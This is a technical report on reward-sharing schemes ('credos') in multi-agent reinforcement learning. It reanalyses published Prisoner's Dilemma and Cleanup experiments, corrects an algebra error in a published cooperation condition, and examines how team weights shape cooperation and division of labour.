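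*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) gives a formula for the selfishness level of two-player dilemmas. If R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and T the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, the level is (T − R) / (2R − T) when T is greater than R, and zero otherwise. The formula holds only if an exploited cooperator gets 0. In the example here, the exploited cooperator gets −1, and the formula gives 0.33 instead of 0.25. Adding 1 to every payoff raises that −1 to 0 without changing the selfishness level. R is then 5 and T is 6, and the formula gives the correct 0.25.

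The selfishness level of a stag hunt is always zero, because joint hunting is already an equilibrium. Yet Peysakhovich and Lerer's self-interested learners failed in this game. The selfishness level measures the temptation to exploit cooperators, but not the risk of being the only one to cooperate. Roesch and colleagues show that in some Prisoner's Dilemmas, adding just enough concern for others' reward to remove the temptation turns the game into a stag hunt, which still carries that risk.

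They also extended the measure to two-player games with many steps, by taking the highest level in any state where the players face a dilemma. They couldn't calculate it for Cleanup and Harvest, so they set α by hand, and α = 100 clearly raised the total reward. This α corresponds to a population weight above 0.99 for any number of agents. The experiment shows that near-total sharing earns more total reward than self-interest, but it gives little evidence of how much sharing is necessary.

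Willis and colleagues set a stricter standard in their work on minimal reward transfer, requiring that cooperation be an agent's best choice whatever the others do. Their self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while this holds, with the rest divided equally among the others. The last column of the table above gives this share for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The stag hunt does need sharing by this standard, and in their example agents can keep at most two thirds of their own reward.

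Players may have to give away more of their reward than necessary if they divide it equally among the others. Willis and colleagues compared two three-player games in which defecting earns a player 1. In the first, cooperating gives 1.5 to each of the other two players. In the second, the players form a circle and cooperating gives 3 to the next player. With equal division, players in either game can keep at most 60% of their reward before defecting becomes the better choice. But in the circle each player depends on only one other, and if it shares only with that player, it can keep 75%. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the best such arrangement for any game of this type. No credo can reproduce the arrangement in the circle, where each player gives reward to one neighbour and receives it from the other. A team weight can still reduce the sharing needed when the agents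 who affect each other most are on the same team.

There may also be more than one threshold. In later work, Willis and colleagues analyse a public good to which N players can contribute any amount, with the group's return per unit contributed dropping from k₁ to k₂ beyond a certain point. Players contribute up to that point if they keep less than k₁/N of their reward, and contribute everything only if they keep less than k₂/N. With six players and returns of 4 and then 2, they contribute up to that point when they keep less than 67% of their reward, and contribute everything when they keep less than 33%.

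In more complex games, it is easier to find the required level of reward exchange by training agents than by calculating it. On a scale where 1 means a common reward, Guo and colleagues looked for the lowest level that achieved at least 95% of the best return. It was 0.25 in a mining game, 0.75 in two versions of Harvest, and 1 in Open Harvest, where holding back is hardest. Unlike the calculated levels, these figures also depend on how well the agents learned.

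### When altruism makes stable outcomes worse

Apt and Schäfer proved that if some α makes the best outcome an equilibrium, every larger α does too. More sharing may still do harm, because a game can have several equilibria and agents may end up in a bad one.

The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) studied players who minimise (1 − λ) times their own cost plus λ times everyone's total cost. In cost-sharing games, where the users of a facility split its cost, the price of anarchy can be as high as n/(1 − λ) for n players, which grows without limit as λ approaches 1. In congestion games, where a resource such as a road becomes more costly with each extra user, the price of anarchy can be as high as (5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ), which rises from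 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for complete altruists.

A cost-sharing example shows how this happens. Ten agents share a facility that costs 15, although one that costs 1 would serve them equally well. A selfish agent pays 1.5 and would pay only 1 if it switched alone, so it switches, and the others then have even more reason to follow. With λ = 0.5, which corresponds to the credo (0.09, 0, 0.91), the agent also considers the group's total cost, which would rise from 15 to 16 if it switched alone because the group would be paying for both facilities. Staying gives 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 15 = 8.25 and switching gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 16 = 8.5, so the agent stays. The others reason the same way, and all ten remain at the expensive facility. Under full sharing, no agent would switch first, however much the current facility cost.

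Altruism thus makes more outcomes stable, both good and bad. Chen and colleagues' upper bounds for the best equilibrium improve with altruism in the same two families of games. In congestion games, the bound falls from twice the optimal cost to the optimal cost. The worst case doesn't always deteriorate either, and it stays at 2 in games where players choose resources whose combined value has diminishing returns. When each player chooses one resource from the same set, the bound for equilibria without randomised choices falls from 1.33 to 1. These figures describe the worst game in each family and don't measure how often learning agents get stuck in bad outcomes.

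### Estimating rewards instead of observing them

Each of these formulas needs the other agents' rewards as an input. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't. During training, an agent sees the others' observations and actions but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own reward from its own observations and actions, then applies the same model to theirs to estimate the reward it would have received in their place.

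The agent can add these estimates to its training reward, as in ordinary reward mixing, or it can leave its reward unchanged and use them to adjust how strongly each action is reinforced, so that an action followed by good results for others becomes more likely. Adding them to the reward worked better for inequity aversion. Adjusting the reinforcement worked better for simple benevolence, which adds a multiple of the others' average reward.

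Mohamed and colleagues tested the method in Cleanup, a version of Harvest, and Escape Room, where some agents must pull a costly lever so that others can leave. In all three, the best agents using estimates earned more in total than self-interested PPO agents and had higher Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' returns and is low if any agent earns almost nothing. In Escape Room and Cleanup, they matched agents that saw the true rewards. With inequity aversion in Cleanup, they earned more than those agents, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards earned more in total, though nearly all of the extra went to one agent. The estimates were poorest in Harvest, where the large penalty for being hit by a beam dominated the reward model.

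A credo could also use such estimates, and its linear form would be an advantage. Such a model predicts the average reward in a given situation. If each prediction is right on average, blending them introduces no systematic error, whereas a formula that compares agents can still be wrong. But an agent has to have experienced a reward to recognise it in others, and one that only cleans may stop encountering apples. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had agents keep retraining the model on past occasions when they had received a reward. The method also works best when all agents value the same things, because an agent that likes apples will assume that everyone else does.

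## When a weighting makes cooperation pay, and what agents learn in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A credo with enough weight on other agents' reward removes the incentive to defect. When a population is divided into teams, the weight required depends on whom an agent meets, because weight on the team's reward gives an agent a reason to help only its teammates. Radke and colleagues derived a condition for when a given credo makes cooperation more rewarding than defection, then trained agents to see what they learned. The published condition contains an algebra error and treats the two players in a meeting as the whole group that shares the reward. With both problems fixed, the incentives explain much of how agents treated their teammates, but not why they so often cooperated with other teams.

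### The published condition and its correction

Suppose an agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing who the other player is. The other player is a teammate with probability ν and an outsider with probability 1 − ν, and all agents have the same credo. Cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by c and raises the other player's by b. The table shows how much the agent gains in each of the three rewards in its blend by cooperating instead of defecting.

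| Part of the blend | Against a teammate | Against an outsider | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | −c | −c | −c |
| Team reward | (b − c)/2 | −c | ν(b + c)/2 − c |
| Population reward | (b − c)/2 | (b − c)/2 | (b − c)/2 |

An act of cooperation adds b − c to the two players' combined reward, so if they share everything, each gets (b − c)/2. Radke and colleagues apply this split to teammates in the team row and to everyone in the population row. When an agent cooperates with an outsider, the team row contains only the cost, because the benefit goes to another team.

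The table leaves out the other player's choice because the other player's cooperation raises the agent's reward by the same amount whether the agent cooperates or defects. So the agent's better choice is the same whatever the other player does. If cooperation is better in a single round, it remains an equilibrium when the game is repeated.

Multiplying each average by its weight in the credo gives the condition for cooperation to pay:

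φ(ν(b + c)/2 − c) + ω(b − c)/2 ≥ ψc

This inequality appears in Radke and colleagues' appendix and is correct for the game as they set it up. The next two steps go wrong. They double the team term to clear its fraction and then divide it by b + c, but leave the other two terms as they were. The version in the main text, which Radke repeats in his thesis, is

φ(ν − 2c/(b + c)) + ω(b − c)/2 ≥ ψc

Rescaling an inequality preserves it only if every term is rescaled by the same factor. Here the team term is too small by a factor of (b + c)/2, which is 3 when b = 5 and c = 1. This correction comes from reworking the appendix for this report and appears in neither the paper nor the thesis.

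The slip matters most for agents that divide their weight between themselves and their team. Take b = 5, c = 1 and ν = 0.5, with no population weight. The correct condition becomes 0.5φ ≥ ψ, so cooperation is favored up to a self weight of 1/3. The published condition becomes φ/6 ≥ ψ, which lowers the limit to 1/7. Radke and colleagues concluded from their version that a self weight of 0.2 is enough to make defection the better choice in this environment. But an agent with the credo (0.2, 0.8, 0) gains 0.4 from the team term and loses 0.2 from the self term by cooperating, so it should cooperate.

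When teammates meet less often, the error has the opposite effect. At ν = 0.2, with the same b and c, the team term is negative, so shrinking it overstates the incentive to cooperate. Agents with no self weight then need a population weight of at least 0.17 to cooperate, but the published condition puts the minimum at only 0.06.

The three corners of the triangle are unaffected because rescaling a single term doesn't change its sign. In both versions, fully team-weighted agents benefit from cooperating if ν is at least 2c/(b + c), the rule Radke and colleagues derived in their 2022 work on teams.

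### What the training reward implies

Even the corrected condition doesn't match the reward the agents train on. It splits the gain from cooperation between two players, whereas the team average divides it among all n teammates and the population average among all N agents. It also counts the full cost c of helping an outsider against a team-weighted agent, although the team average falls by only c/n.

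The effective weights from the three-part formula avoid both problems. The calculations that follow are made here and are not Radke and colleagues' own. Cooperating takes c from the agent and gives b to its partner, so it pays if b times the effective weight on the partner is at least c times the effective weight on the agent itself. In the experiments, agents see their partner's team number before they choose, so they can treat the two kinds of partner differently. Cooperating with a teammate pays if

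(b − c)(φ/n + ω/N) ≥ ψc

and cooperating with an outsider pays if

ω(b − c)/N ≥ (ψ + φ/n)c.

Increasing the team weight φ favours cooperation in the first inequality but discourages it in the second. An agent that cares about its team has a reason to help teammates, but also a reason not to help anyone else, because doing so lowers the team's reward.

With 25 agents in five teams of five and b = 5, the credo (0.2, 0.8, 0) gives an effective weight of 0.36 to the agent's own reward and 0.16 to each teammate's. Helping a teammate is worth 5 × 0.16 = 0.8 to the agent. The weighted cost of helping is 0.36 when c = 1, 0.72 when c = 2 and 1.08 when c = 3, so cooperation increases the agent's mixed reward when c is 1 or 2 but reduces it when c is 3. Under (0.2, 0, 0.8), the weights are 0.232 on the agent's own reward and 0.032 on anyone else's. Helping is then worth 0.16, which is less than the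 weighted cost of 0.232 even at c = 1.

The next table extends the calculation. The second and third columns show the largest self weight at which cooperating with a teammate is still worthwhile, depending on where the rest of the weight goes. The last two give the number of credos, out of the 21 in the experimental grid, that make cooperation worthwhile.

| Cost c | Largest ψ, rest on the team | Largest ψ, rest on the population | Credos favouring cooperation with teammates | Credos favouring cooperation with outsiders |
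|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 6 | 1 |

A team weight can offset much more self-interest than a population weight of the same size, because it is spread over five agents instead of 25. The limit of 0.14 for c = 1 is equivalent to the population weight of 0.86 that Apt and Schäfer's measure gave for 25 agents who meet in pairs. The few credos that give agents a reason to help agents outside their team have no self weight and put most or all of the weight on the population.

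Under the published condition, the credo (0.2, 0, 0.8) favours cooperation at all three costs, however often teammates meet, but under the averages it favours defection at all three. The corrected stage-game condition gives the same answer as the published one because this credo has no team weight, so the experiments can show which approach describes the agents better.

The averages also change the rule for a fully team-weighted agent that has to choose one action for everyone it meets. Helping a teammate raises its reward by (b − c)/n, and helping an outsider lowers it by c/n. Cooperating with everyone is therefore worthwhile if ν is at least c/b, which is always lower than the earlier threshold of 2c/(b + c). With b = 5 and c = 1, one meeting in five has to be with a teammate, compared with one in three under the earlier rule.

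### How the agents trained

Both sets of experiments used DQN agents that met at random and saw only each other's team number. Once everyone had played, each agent received its blended reward, which depended on its own meetings and those of everyone whose reward it shared. It stored its counterpart's team number, its own action and the reward, then updated its network on a random batch of 32 stored meetings. An agent played about two rounds per episode, whatever the team structure, because it drew one counterpart and was drawn once on average by others.

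An agent's choice does not affect whom it meets next, so future rewards give it no additional reason to cooperate, even with a discount factor of 0.99. A well-trained agent should pick the action with the higher immediate reward against each team.

According to Radke, reinforcement learning agents are known to fail to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when they meet random partners. Earlier work overcame this by letting agents choose their partners or cut ties with bad ones, but the agents in this setting could do neither.

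### Teams that share everything

In the 2022 experiments, Radke and colleagues trained 30 agents that shared reward fully within their teams. They fixed c at 1, set b to 2, 5 or 10, and divided the population in six ways, from two teams of 15 to 15 teams of two. A counterpart was equally likely to come from any team, so ν was 1 divided by the number of teams. For comparison, they trained 30 self-interested agents and a single team of 30. They ran each experiment five times, for a million episodes each time.

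By their rule, defection was the better choice in 13 of the 18 combinations of team structure and benefit. By the rule based on averages, it was better in only nine and exactly tied with cooperation in three more. Both counts apply to agents that can't tell teammates from outsiders, but these agents could, so in all 18 cases their incentive was to cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else.

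At b = 2, the agents did roughly that. With five teams of six, they learned almost immediately to cooperate with teammates, and they defected against outsiders. Rewards across team structures were also consistent with the incentives. If agents help only teammates, the average reward per meeting is ν(b − c), which falls as the number of teams rises.

At b = 5, agents in the same five teams also learned to cooperate with outsiders, as did agents in every other team structure at b = 5 and b = 10. All of these populations earned about as much as the single team of 30, even though agents on different teams shared no reward. These populations included one with 15 teams of two, where only one meeting in 15 was with a teammate.

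Full sharing produces the highest possible total reward in this game, so teams could at most match it. They did so without rewarding agents for other teams' success.

### Mixed credos

In the later credo experiments, with 25 agents in five teams, Radke and colleagues fixed b at 5 and combined three costs (1, 2 and 3) with three chances of meeting a teammate (ν = 0.06, 0.2 and 0.5), giving nine environments. At ν = 0.06, an agent's partner was about four times as likely to come from any given other team as from its own. At ν = 0.2, the partner was equally likely to come from any of the five teams, and at ν = 0.5 it was four times as likely to come from the agent's own team as from any given other team. The researchers tested 21 credos in each environment with five random seeds, or 945 training runs in total.

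The first experiments tested the corners of the triangle, with c = 1 and ν = 0.2. Self-interested agents defected against everyone, and agents under full sharing cooperated with everyone. Fully team-weighted agents quickly began to cooperate with teammates, and nearly all of them came to cooperate with outsiders at the same time. If they had followed their incentives, they would have cooperated only with teammates, or in about 20% of their meetings. Radke adds that only one agent in all the trials learned to defect against outsiders, which is one in 125, given five trials of 25 agents.

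Fully team-weighted agents learned to cooperate in five of the nine environments. The published condition favours defection in eight of the nine, so at least four of the five successes went against it. The rule based on averages instead favours cooperation with everyone in two environments, where half of all meetings are with teammates and the cost c is 1 or 2. It gives a tie in a third, where ν = 0.2 and c = 1. Even if the tie counts as support, at least two of the five successes had no support from the incentives.

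At c = 1, agents with a self weight of 0.2 still cooperated if most of the remaining weight was on the team, and they cooperated more than agents with most of it on the population. Cooperation under high team weights fell when the cost rose to 3. The effective weights predict these results for meetings between teammates. With the rest of the weight on the team, a self weight of 0.2 is below the limit of 0.44 at c = 1 and above the limit of 0.12 at c = 3. With the rest on the population, 0.2 is above the limit at every cost. The published condition, by contrast, favours (0.2, 0, 0.8) over (0.2, 0.8, 0) in every environment.

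Radke and colleagues concluded from these experiments that teammates don't need fully shared interests to cooperate, which matters if different manufacturers build the agents or if some team members are people. That conclusion is sound for teammates, but the effective weights imply a limit on the self weight that falls as the team grows. The limit is 0.44 for a team of five at c = 1, and it would be 0.17 for a team of 20 with no population weight.

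### Why agents cooperated with outsiders

The cooperation between teams is harder to explain. In the 2022 paper, Radke and colleagues called the agents' policies "reciprocally pro-social". They compared cooperation with teammates to kin selection, in which animals help their relatives, and cooperation with other teams to direct reciprocity, in which individuals help those that have helped them.

The comparison with reciprocity doesn't fit the experiment. An agent can't recognise the individual that helped it. It could in principle reciprocate towards a whole team, by gradually learning to defect against teams that defect. But a partner's cooperation adds the same amount to the agent's reward whichever action the agent takes, so an agent that estimates its rewards correctly has no reason to retaliate. For example, the other agents went on cooperating even though the lone defector gave nothing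 to the outsiders it met.

A simpler explanation is that helping outsiders lowers a team-weighted agent's reward very little. The team average divides the cost c by n, so with c = 1 and a team of five the penalty is 0.2 per meeting. The average also includes the results of all the teammates' meetings. When an outsider cooperates with any member, everyone on the team gains 5/5 = 1, which is five times the penalty. An agent may well fail to detect a difference of 0.2 among changes of that size.

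The effect of b partly fits this idea. With teams of six and c = 1, the penalty for helping an outsider is 1/6 at both b = 2 and b = 5, so its size alone can't explain why agents defected at b = 2 and cooperated at b = 5. But an outsider's decision changes the team average by 2/6 at b = 2 and by 5/6 at b = 5, which makes the same penalty harder to detect when b is larger.

But an agent that doesn't notice the penalty should be indifferent between the two actions. Agents would then play erratically, or some would cooperate and others defect, rather than 124 out of 125 cooperating.

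In a later experiment, reported in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) trained two teams of equal size with b = 5 and c = 1. Agents shared reward fully within their teams, but only 3% of their encounters were with teammates. Teams ranged from one to 30 agents, and each experiment had 20 trials.

Agents with no teammates defected, while agents with one teammate learned to cooperate and earned a high reward. The benefit faded as teams grew, and in teams of 30 the average reward approached 2, which is what agents earn by choosing at random. The penalty is 0.5 in a team of two, the largest for any team, and about 0.03 in a team of 30. A small penalty can therefore explain why agents in very large teams never settled on an action, but not why agents with one teammate cooperated.

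Radke and colleagues also compared the networks' estimates of the value of cooperating with outsiders and of defecting against them. The gap was much wider with one teammate than with none, then shrank as teams grew, leaving little difference in teams of 30. Agents with one teammate had thus learned a clear preference for cooperation and hadn't simply overlooked that defecting against an outsider would have earned each of them 0.5 more.

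In the credo paper, Radke and colleagues hypothesise that sharing reduces the variance of the reward for a given action, and that meetings with teammates provide a strong signal in favour of cooperation. The first part is doubtful, because averaging over n roughly independent rewards reduces their random variation by a factor of √n but the agent's own penalty for cooperating by a factor of n. With five teammates, the noise falls by a factor of 2.2 and the penalty by a factor of 5, so the penalty becomes harder to detect. This helps to explain why agents fail to learn defection, but it gives them no reason to prefer cooperation.

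The second part is more promising because each agent has a single network for all teams, with two hidden layers of 200 units, so what it learns about its own team can affect its estimates for the others. In a team of five at c = 1, an agent gains 0.8 by helping a teammate and loses 0.2 by helping an outsider. It could learn early that cooperating increases its reward and then cooperate with everyone.

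Still, this can't be the whole explanation. If the network didn't distinguish between teams at all, it would learn the action that is better on average, and would cooperate only if ν were at least c/b. That matches the agents' behaviour in some cases. With five teams and b = 2, ν is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5, and agents defected against outsiders. With five teams and b = 5, ν is exactly at the threshold of 0.2. But agents in 15 teams of two also cooperated at b = 5, where ν was only 0.07, and agents with one teammate did so when ν was 0.03. In these cases, even an agent that confused teammates with outsiders would lose far more by helping outsiders than it would gain by helping teammates.

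Radke and colleagues also measured the sharpest curvature of the loss surface, where loss is the error that the network reduces as it trains. They did so because a flatter surface makes it harder for training to converge. The curvature was highest in teams of two and five and lower in larger teams, which fits with the erratic play of teams of 30. However, the surface was also flat for agents without teammates, which easily learned to defect, so curvature seems to accompany successful cooperation more than it explains it.

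Another possibility is that learning at the same time distorts the agents' reward estimates. If an agent mostly defected early in training, when others were defecting too, and mostly cooperated later, when others cooperated, its stored meetings would link cooperation with high rewards even though its own choice didn't cause them. This would produce the clear preference for cooperation that the estimates show. But this effect should fade if agents keep trying both actions, and Radke notes that continued random exploration kept cooperation from reaching 100%. None of the experiments separates this effect from the other possible explanations.

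Whatever the cause, agents that give no weight to other teams' rewards could each do slightly better by defecting against outsiders. Their cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, and longer training or a more accurate learning algorithm might undo it. An experiment could test this by freezing all but one agent in a population that has learned to cooperate, then training that agent further. If it learned to defect, the cooperation would have depended on all the agents learning together.

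## Total reward and division of labour in Cleanup

In Cleanup, teams earned more total reward than full sharing did, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma they could at best match it. A population without team weights also earned more than full sharing in Cleanup when its agents gave their own reward a little extra weight. In typical trials of the highest-earning populations, two agents cleaned the river and four picked apples, while under full sharing too many agents cleaned.

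### Four ways to divide six agents

In 2022, Radke and colleagues compared team structures in which teammates shared reward fully. They used six agents because five, the number in most earlier Cleanup studies, can't form several equal teams. Each agent learned with PPO for 160 million timesteps (160,000 episodes), and each structure had eight trials.

| Team structure | Most common roles | Mean population reward |
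|---|---|---|
| One team of six (full sharing) | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers | Baseline |
| Two teams of three | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers | 33% above baseline |
| Three teams of two | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers | 33% above baseline |
| Six teams of one (self-interest) | 1 cleaner, 5 free-riders | Lowest |

The 33% figure comes from Radke's thesis. Three teams of two settled into their roles slightly sooner than two teams of three, but both ended up with about the same reward. Under full sharing, two of the eight trials produced three cleaners and three pickers instead of the usual four and two. Those populations also earned less than populations divided into teams.

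Two cleaners can be spread evenly over two teams but not over three. With three teams of two, one team therefore has no cleaner and free-rides on the work of the other two. The population still earns a third more than it does when all agents have the same interests.

Two cleaners and four pickers remained the best arrangement when Radke and colleagues changed the waste and apple settings. McKee and colleagues had earlier treated specialisation in Cleanup as a bad sign, because it leaves some agents doing all the unrewarded work. Radke and colleagues see it as a good sign, because designers of teams often pick members to fill particular roles, and here the agents found the roles themselves from their team's reward alone.

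### The 21 credos

In the credo experiments, published in 2023, Radke and colleagues kept the three teams of two, varied the weights and again trained for 160 million timesteps. They averaged reward over the last 40,000 episodes, a quarter of training.

Self-interested agents earned the least. With full sharing, agents earned 230.3 each per episode. Moving a fifth of the weight from the population to the agent itself, which gives (0.2, 0, 0.8), raised this by 33% to 305.5. With no weight on the population, shifting weight from the agent to its team also raised the reward, from 249.8 at (0.4, 0.6, 0) to 299.4 at (0.2, 0.8, 0).

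The five best credos were (0, 1, 0), (0.2, 0.8, 0), (0, 0.8, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). The first four listed have a team weight of 0.6 or more and lie next to each other in the triangle of credos. The credo (0.2, 0, 0.8) has no team weight and lies on the opposite side. Radke and colleagues compare its result with a 2020 finding by Durugkar, Liebman and Stone that a group with a shared task did best when its members kept some preferences of their own about how to do it.

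The best five of 21 averages will tend to include some that were lucky in their eight trials, and Radke and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the ranking should be read with some caution. The result for (0, 1, 0) is the least likely to be luck, because the same arrangement, three teams of two, had already done well in 2022. For the same reason, it isn't an independent discovery. Full sharing also appears in both papers, and the only apparent difference is that agents in the credo experiments still saw each other in three team colours.

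### Cleaners and pickers

An agent that cleans in one trial may pick apples in another, so averaging each agent's behaviour over all eight trials would hide the division of labour. Radke and colleagues therefore show a single trial for each credo they examine, chosen to represent the behaviour that agents learned most often.

Under full sharing, the population did plenty of cleaning but had too few agents to collect the apples that grew. Four agents cleaned and two picked, and each picker ate just over 700 apples per episode. An agent can eat at most one apple per timestep, or 1,000 per episode, so two pickers could not have raised the average across all six agents above 333 even if apples had been unlimited.

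With reward weights of (0.2, 0, 0.8), two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each. That was somewhat fewer per picker than under full sharing, but there were twice as many pickers.

The two credos without population weight show that too little cleaning reduces the apple harvest. With (0.4, 0.6, 0), only one team fully divided the work, with one member cleaning the river and the other picking apples. On another team, one agent picked apples while its teammate split its time between cleaning and picking. Neither member of the third team cleaned. This amounted to fewer than two full-time cleaners, and the four main pickers averaged just over 400 apples each. With (0.2, 0.8, 0), a second team divided the work, and four pickers again collected about 600 apples each.

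### Why cleaners stay at the river

A cleaner's reward is its share of the reward from apples that others pick. If it moves to the orchard, it gets a larger share of the reward from each apple it eats, but fewer apples grow. Whether the move increases its reward depends on how much the harvest falls.

The effective weights determine how far the harvest must fall before a cleaner loses reward by switching to picking. In an example with two cleaners and four pickers who eat equal amounts, one cleaner becomes a fifth picker and eats as much as each of the others. Under (0.2, 0, 0.8), it gets 0.133 for each apple anyone eats while it is cleaning. As a picker, it gets 0.333 for each apple it eats itself, which is a fifth of the total, and 0.133 for each of the rest, or 0.173 per apple on average. Switching therefore lowers its reward if the harvest falls by more than 23%. The table repeats the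 calculation for other credos, assuming that the two cleaners belong to different teams, as they did in the trials with high team weights.

| Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | Fall in the harvest that makes leaving the river a mistake | Reported reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), full sharing | Any fall | 230.3 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | More than 23% | 305.5 |
| (0, 0.8, 0.2) | More than 31% | At least 30% above full sharing |
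| (0, 1, 0) | More than 38% | At least 30% above full sharing |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | More than 44% | At least 30% above full sharing |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | More than 50% | 299.4 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | More than 63% | 249.8 |
| (1, 0, 0), self-interest | The whole harvest | Lowest |

Losing the second cleaner probably destroys a large part of the harvest, since few apples grew in the self-interested populations with one cleaner. That would keep both cleaners in place under the five best credos. It would also explain why the second cleaner kept wandering off to pick apples at (0.4, 0.6, 0), where a cleaner should stay only if its departure would destroy nearly two thirds of the harvest.

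Pickers also need an incentive to keep picking. By the same reasoning, a picker under (0.2, 0, 0.8) gains by becoming a third cleaner only if this increases the harvest by more than 38%. Under (0.2, 0.8, 0), a member of the team without a cleaner would need an increase of more than 88%. Under the same weights, a picker whose teammate already cleans should never switch to cleaning, because neither would then collect any apples and both would earn nothing.

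These thresholds explain why a good division of labour can last, but they don't predict which credos will lead to one. The credos (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) have thresholds of 31% and 38%, well within the range of the five best credos, but neither is among those five. Perhaps eight trials were too few to rank neighbouring credos reliably. The calculation also compares complete changes of role, whereas a learning agent changes its policy gradually.

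Temptation can't explain the outcome under full sharing, because each agent's reward is the population's average, so a surplus cleaner who moved to the orchard would gain whenever the population did. Radke and colleagues write that the reward received from the two pickers suppresses the cleaners' desire to pick apples, and that the population is stuck in a local minimum. They seem right about the local minimum, but the claim about desire is misleading if it means that picking isn't worthwhile, because reward that arrives anyway doesn't reduce the value of an extra apple.

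The shared reward can make it hard for a surplus cleaner to learn that picking is valuable. A cleaner in this population receives about 0.23 per timestep from the pickers, whatever it does. Each apple it picks adds 0.167, or nothing if a picker would soon have eaten the same apple. Under the (0.2, 0, 0.8) weighting, taking that apple before the picker does earns the cleaner an extra 0.2. This draws surplus cleaners to the orchard even when their first attempts at picking add nothing to the total reward, and some become good at it.

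### Apple counts that don't fit the averages

The published apple counts and average rewards are inconsistent for two of the four credos. They should agree, because an apple is worth 1 and sharing only redistributes that reward.

| Credo | Apples in the typical trial | Average these imply | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 pickers, just over 700 each | 233 | 230.3 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 4 pickers, about 600 each | 400 | 305.5 |
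| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 4 main pickers, just over 400 each | 267 | 249.8 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 4 pickers, about 600 each | 400 | 299.4 |

Taken at face value, the apples would put (0.2, 0, 0.8) about 70% ahead of full sharing, not 33%.

The most likely reason is that the apple counts come from one trial, while the averages cover eight. Some populations with the better credos may have settled on worse roles, which would pull the average down. But if those populations did as badly as populations did under full sharing, only three or four of the eight could have reached 400. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that agents with high team weights consistently learned this division of labour.

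The counts could instead come from the very end of training, while the averages cover the whole last quarter. Reward would then have had to climb steeply in that quarter, from roughly 210 to 400 if the rise was steady. This seems unlikely because the learning rate had been at a hundredth of its initial value since the first eighth of training.

Punishment is a third possible explanation for the gap. If the penalties were those in Hughes and colleagues' version of Cleanup, each hit would lower the population's total reward by 51, and 11 hits per episode would account for the whole gap at (0.2, 0, 0.8). Eleven hits among 6,000 actions would still be rare. The small gap under (0.4, 0.6, 0) counts against this explanation, because the four main pickers there might well hit each other occasionally when crowded into an orchard.

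The 33% improvement compares averages over all eight trials, so it doesn't depend on the answer. The answer matters more for the account of the roles, which explains why a population with four pickers can earn more than one with two. The typical trials evidently overstate how much more the average population earned.

### Later runs by the same group

In 2023, Radke and Tilbury reran two of these settings with a newer version of RLlib, the software library that trains the agents. With unchanged settings, the agents learned more gradually than before, so Radke and Tilbury doubled training to 320 million timesteps. They ran four trials of each setting.

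Full sharing now led to three cleaners and three pickers, with a reward of 264. Radke and Tilbury call this the known result from earlier work, but the typical trial in the credo paper had four cleaners and two pickers. So the roles that emerge under full sharing seem to depend on details of the learning software as well as the reward.

The change did not alter the ranking. Agents with the credo (0, 1, 0) again divided into two cleaners and four pickers and earned clearly more than agents under full sharing. Agents that adjusted their own credos earned 320, slightly less than the (0, 1, 0) agents, whose lead over full sharing must therefore have been more than 21%.

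In a separate set of ten trials, Radke and colleagues trained a single team of varying size. In a team of four, two agents cleaned the river, one in the upper half and the other in the lower half. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch, so their efforts overlapped and produced few additional apples. So when six agents fully share rewards, they can waste labour because too many of them clean and because they clean the same place.

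### An independent test

The closest work to an outside replication is by Guo and colleagues, who trained PPO agents at several levels of reward exchange in their own version of Cleanup. The ratio in the table below is the weight on another agent's reward divided by the weight on the agent's own, so 0 is self-interest and 1 is full sharing. The second column converts each ratio to a credo for six agents, to compare with Radke and colleagues' grid.

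| Ratio | Equivalent credo for six agents | Mean return (± standard deviation) | Compared with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 ± 0 | No return |
| 0.25 | (0.33, 0, 0.67) | 1,260 ± 87 | 30% more |
| 0.5 | (0.14, 0, 0.86) | 1,780 ± 340 | 84% more |
| 0.75 | (0.05, 0, 0.95) | 1,310 ± 410 | 35% more |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 970 ± 90 | Baseline |

The credo (0.2, 0, 0.8) has a ratio of 0.4, which lies between the two middle rows of partial sharing, where total reward was 30% and 84% higher than with full sharing. This is good evidence that the credo's success over eight trials in 2023 was not due to chance. The results also cover part of the range between self weights of 0 and 0.2, which the credo grid did not test. Even a self weight of about 0.05 may help, but this is uncertain because returns at a ratio of 0.75 varied widely.

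Differences between the two set-ups make the agreement more impressive but the size of the gain harder to compare. Guo and colleagues' version requires three cleaners, and their main training curves come from agents that share one policy network, whereas each of Radke and colleagues' agents learned its own policy.

Another experiment in the same suite used the formula for social value orientation that penalises an agent for missing a target angle. Returns in Cleanup rose with every step towards altruism, from 0.02 at 0° to 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. Even the 90° setting is not full sharing, because an agent still receives the full +1 for an apple it eats, less any change in the penalty. Its return was also higher than the 970 under full sharing.

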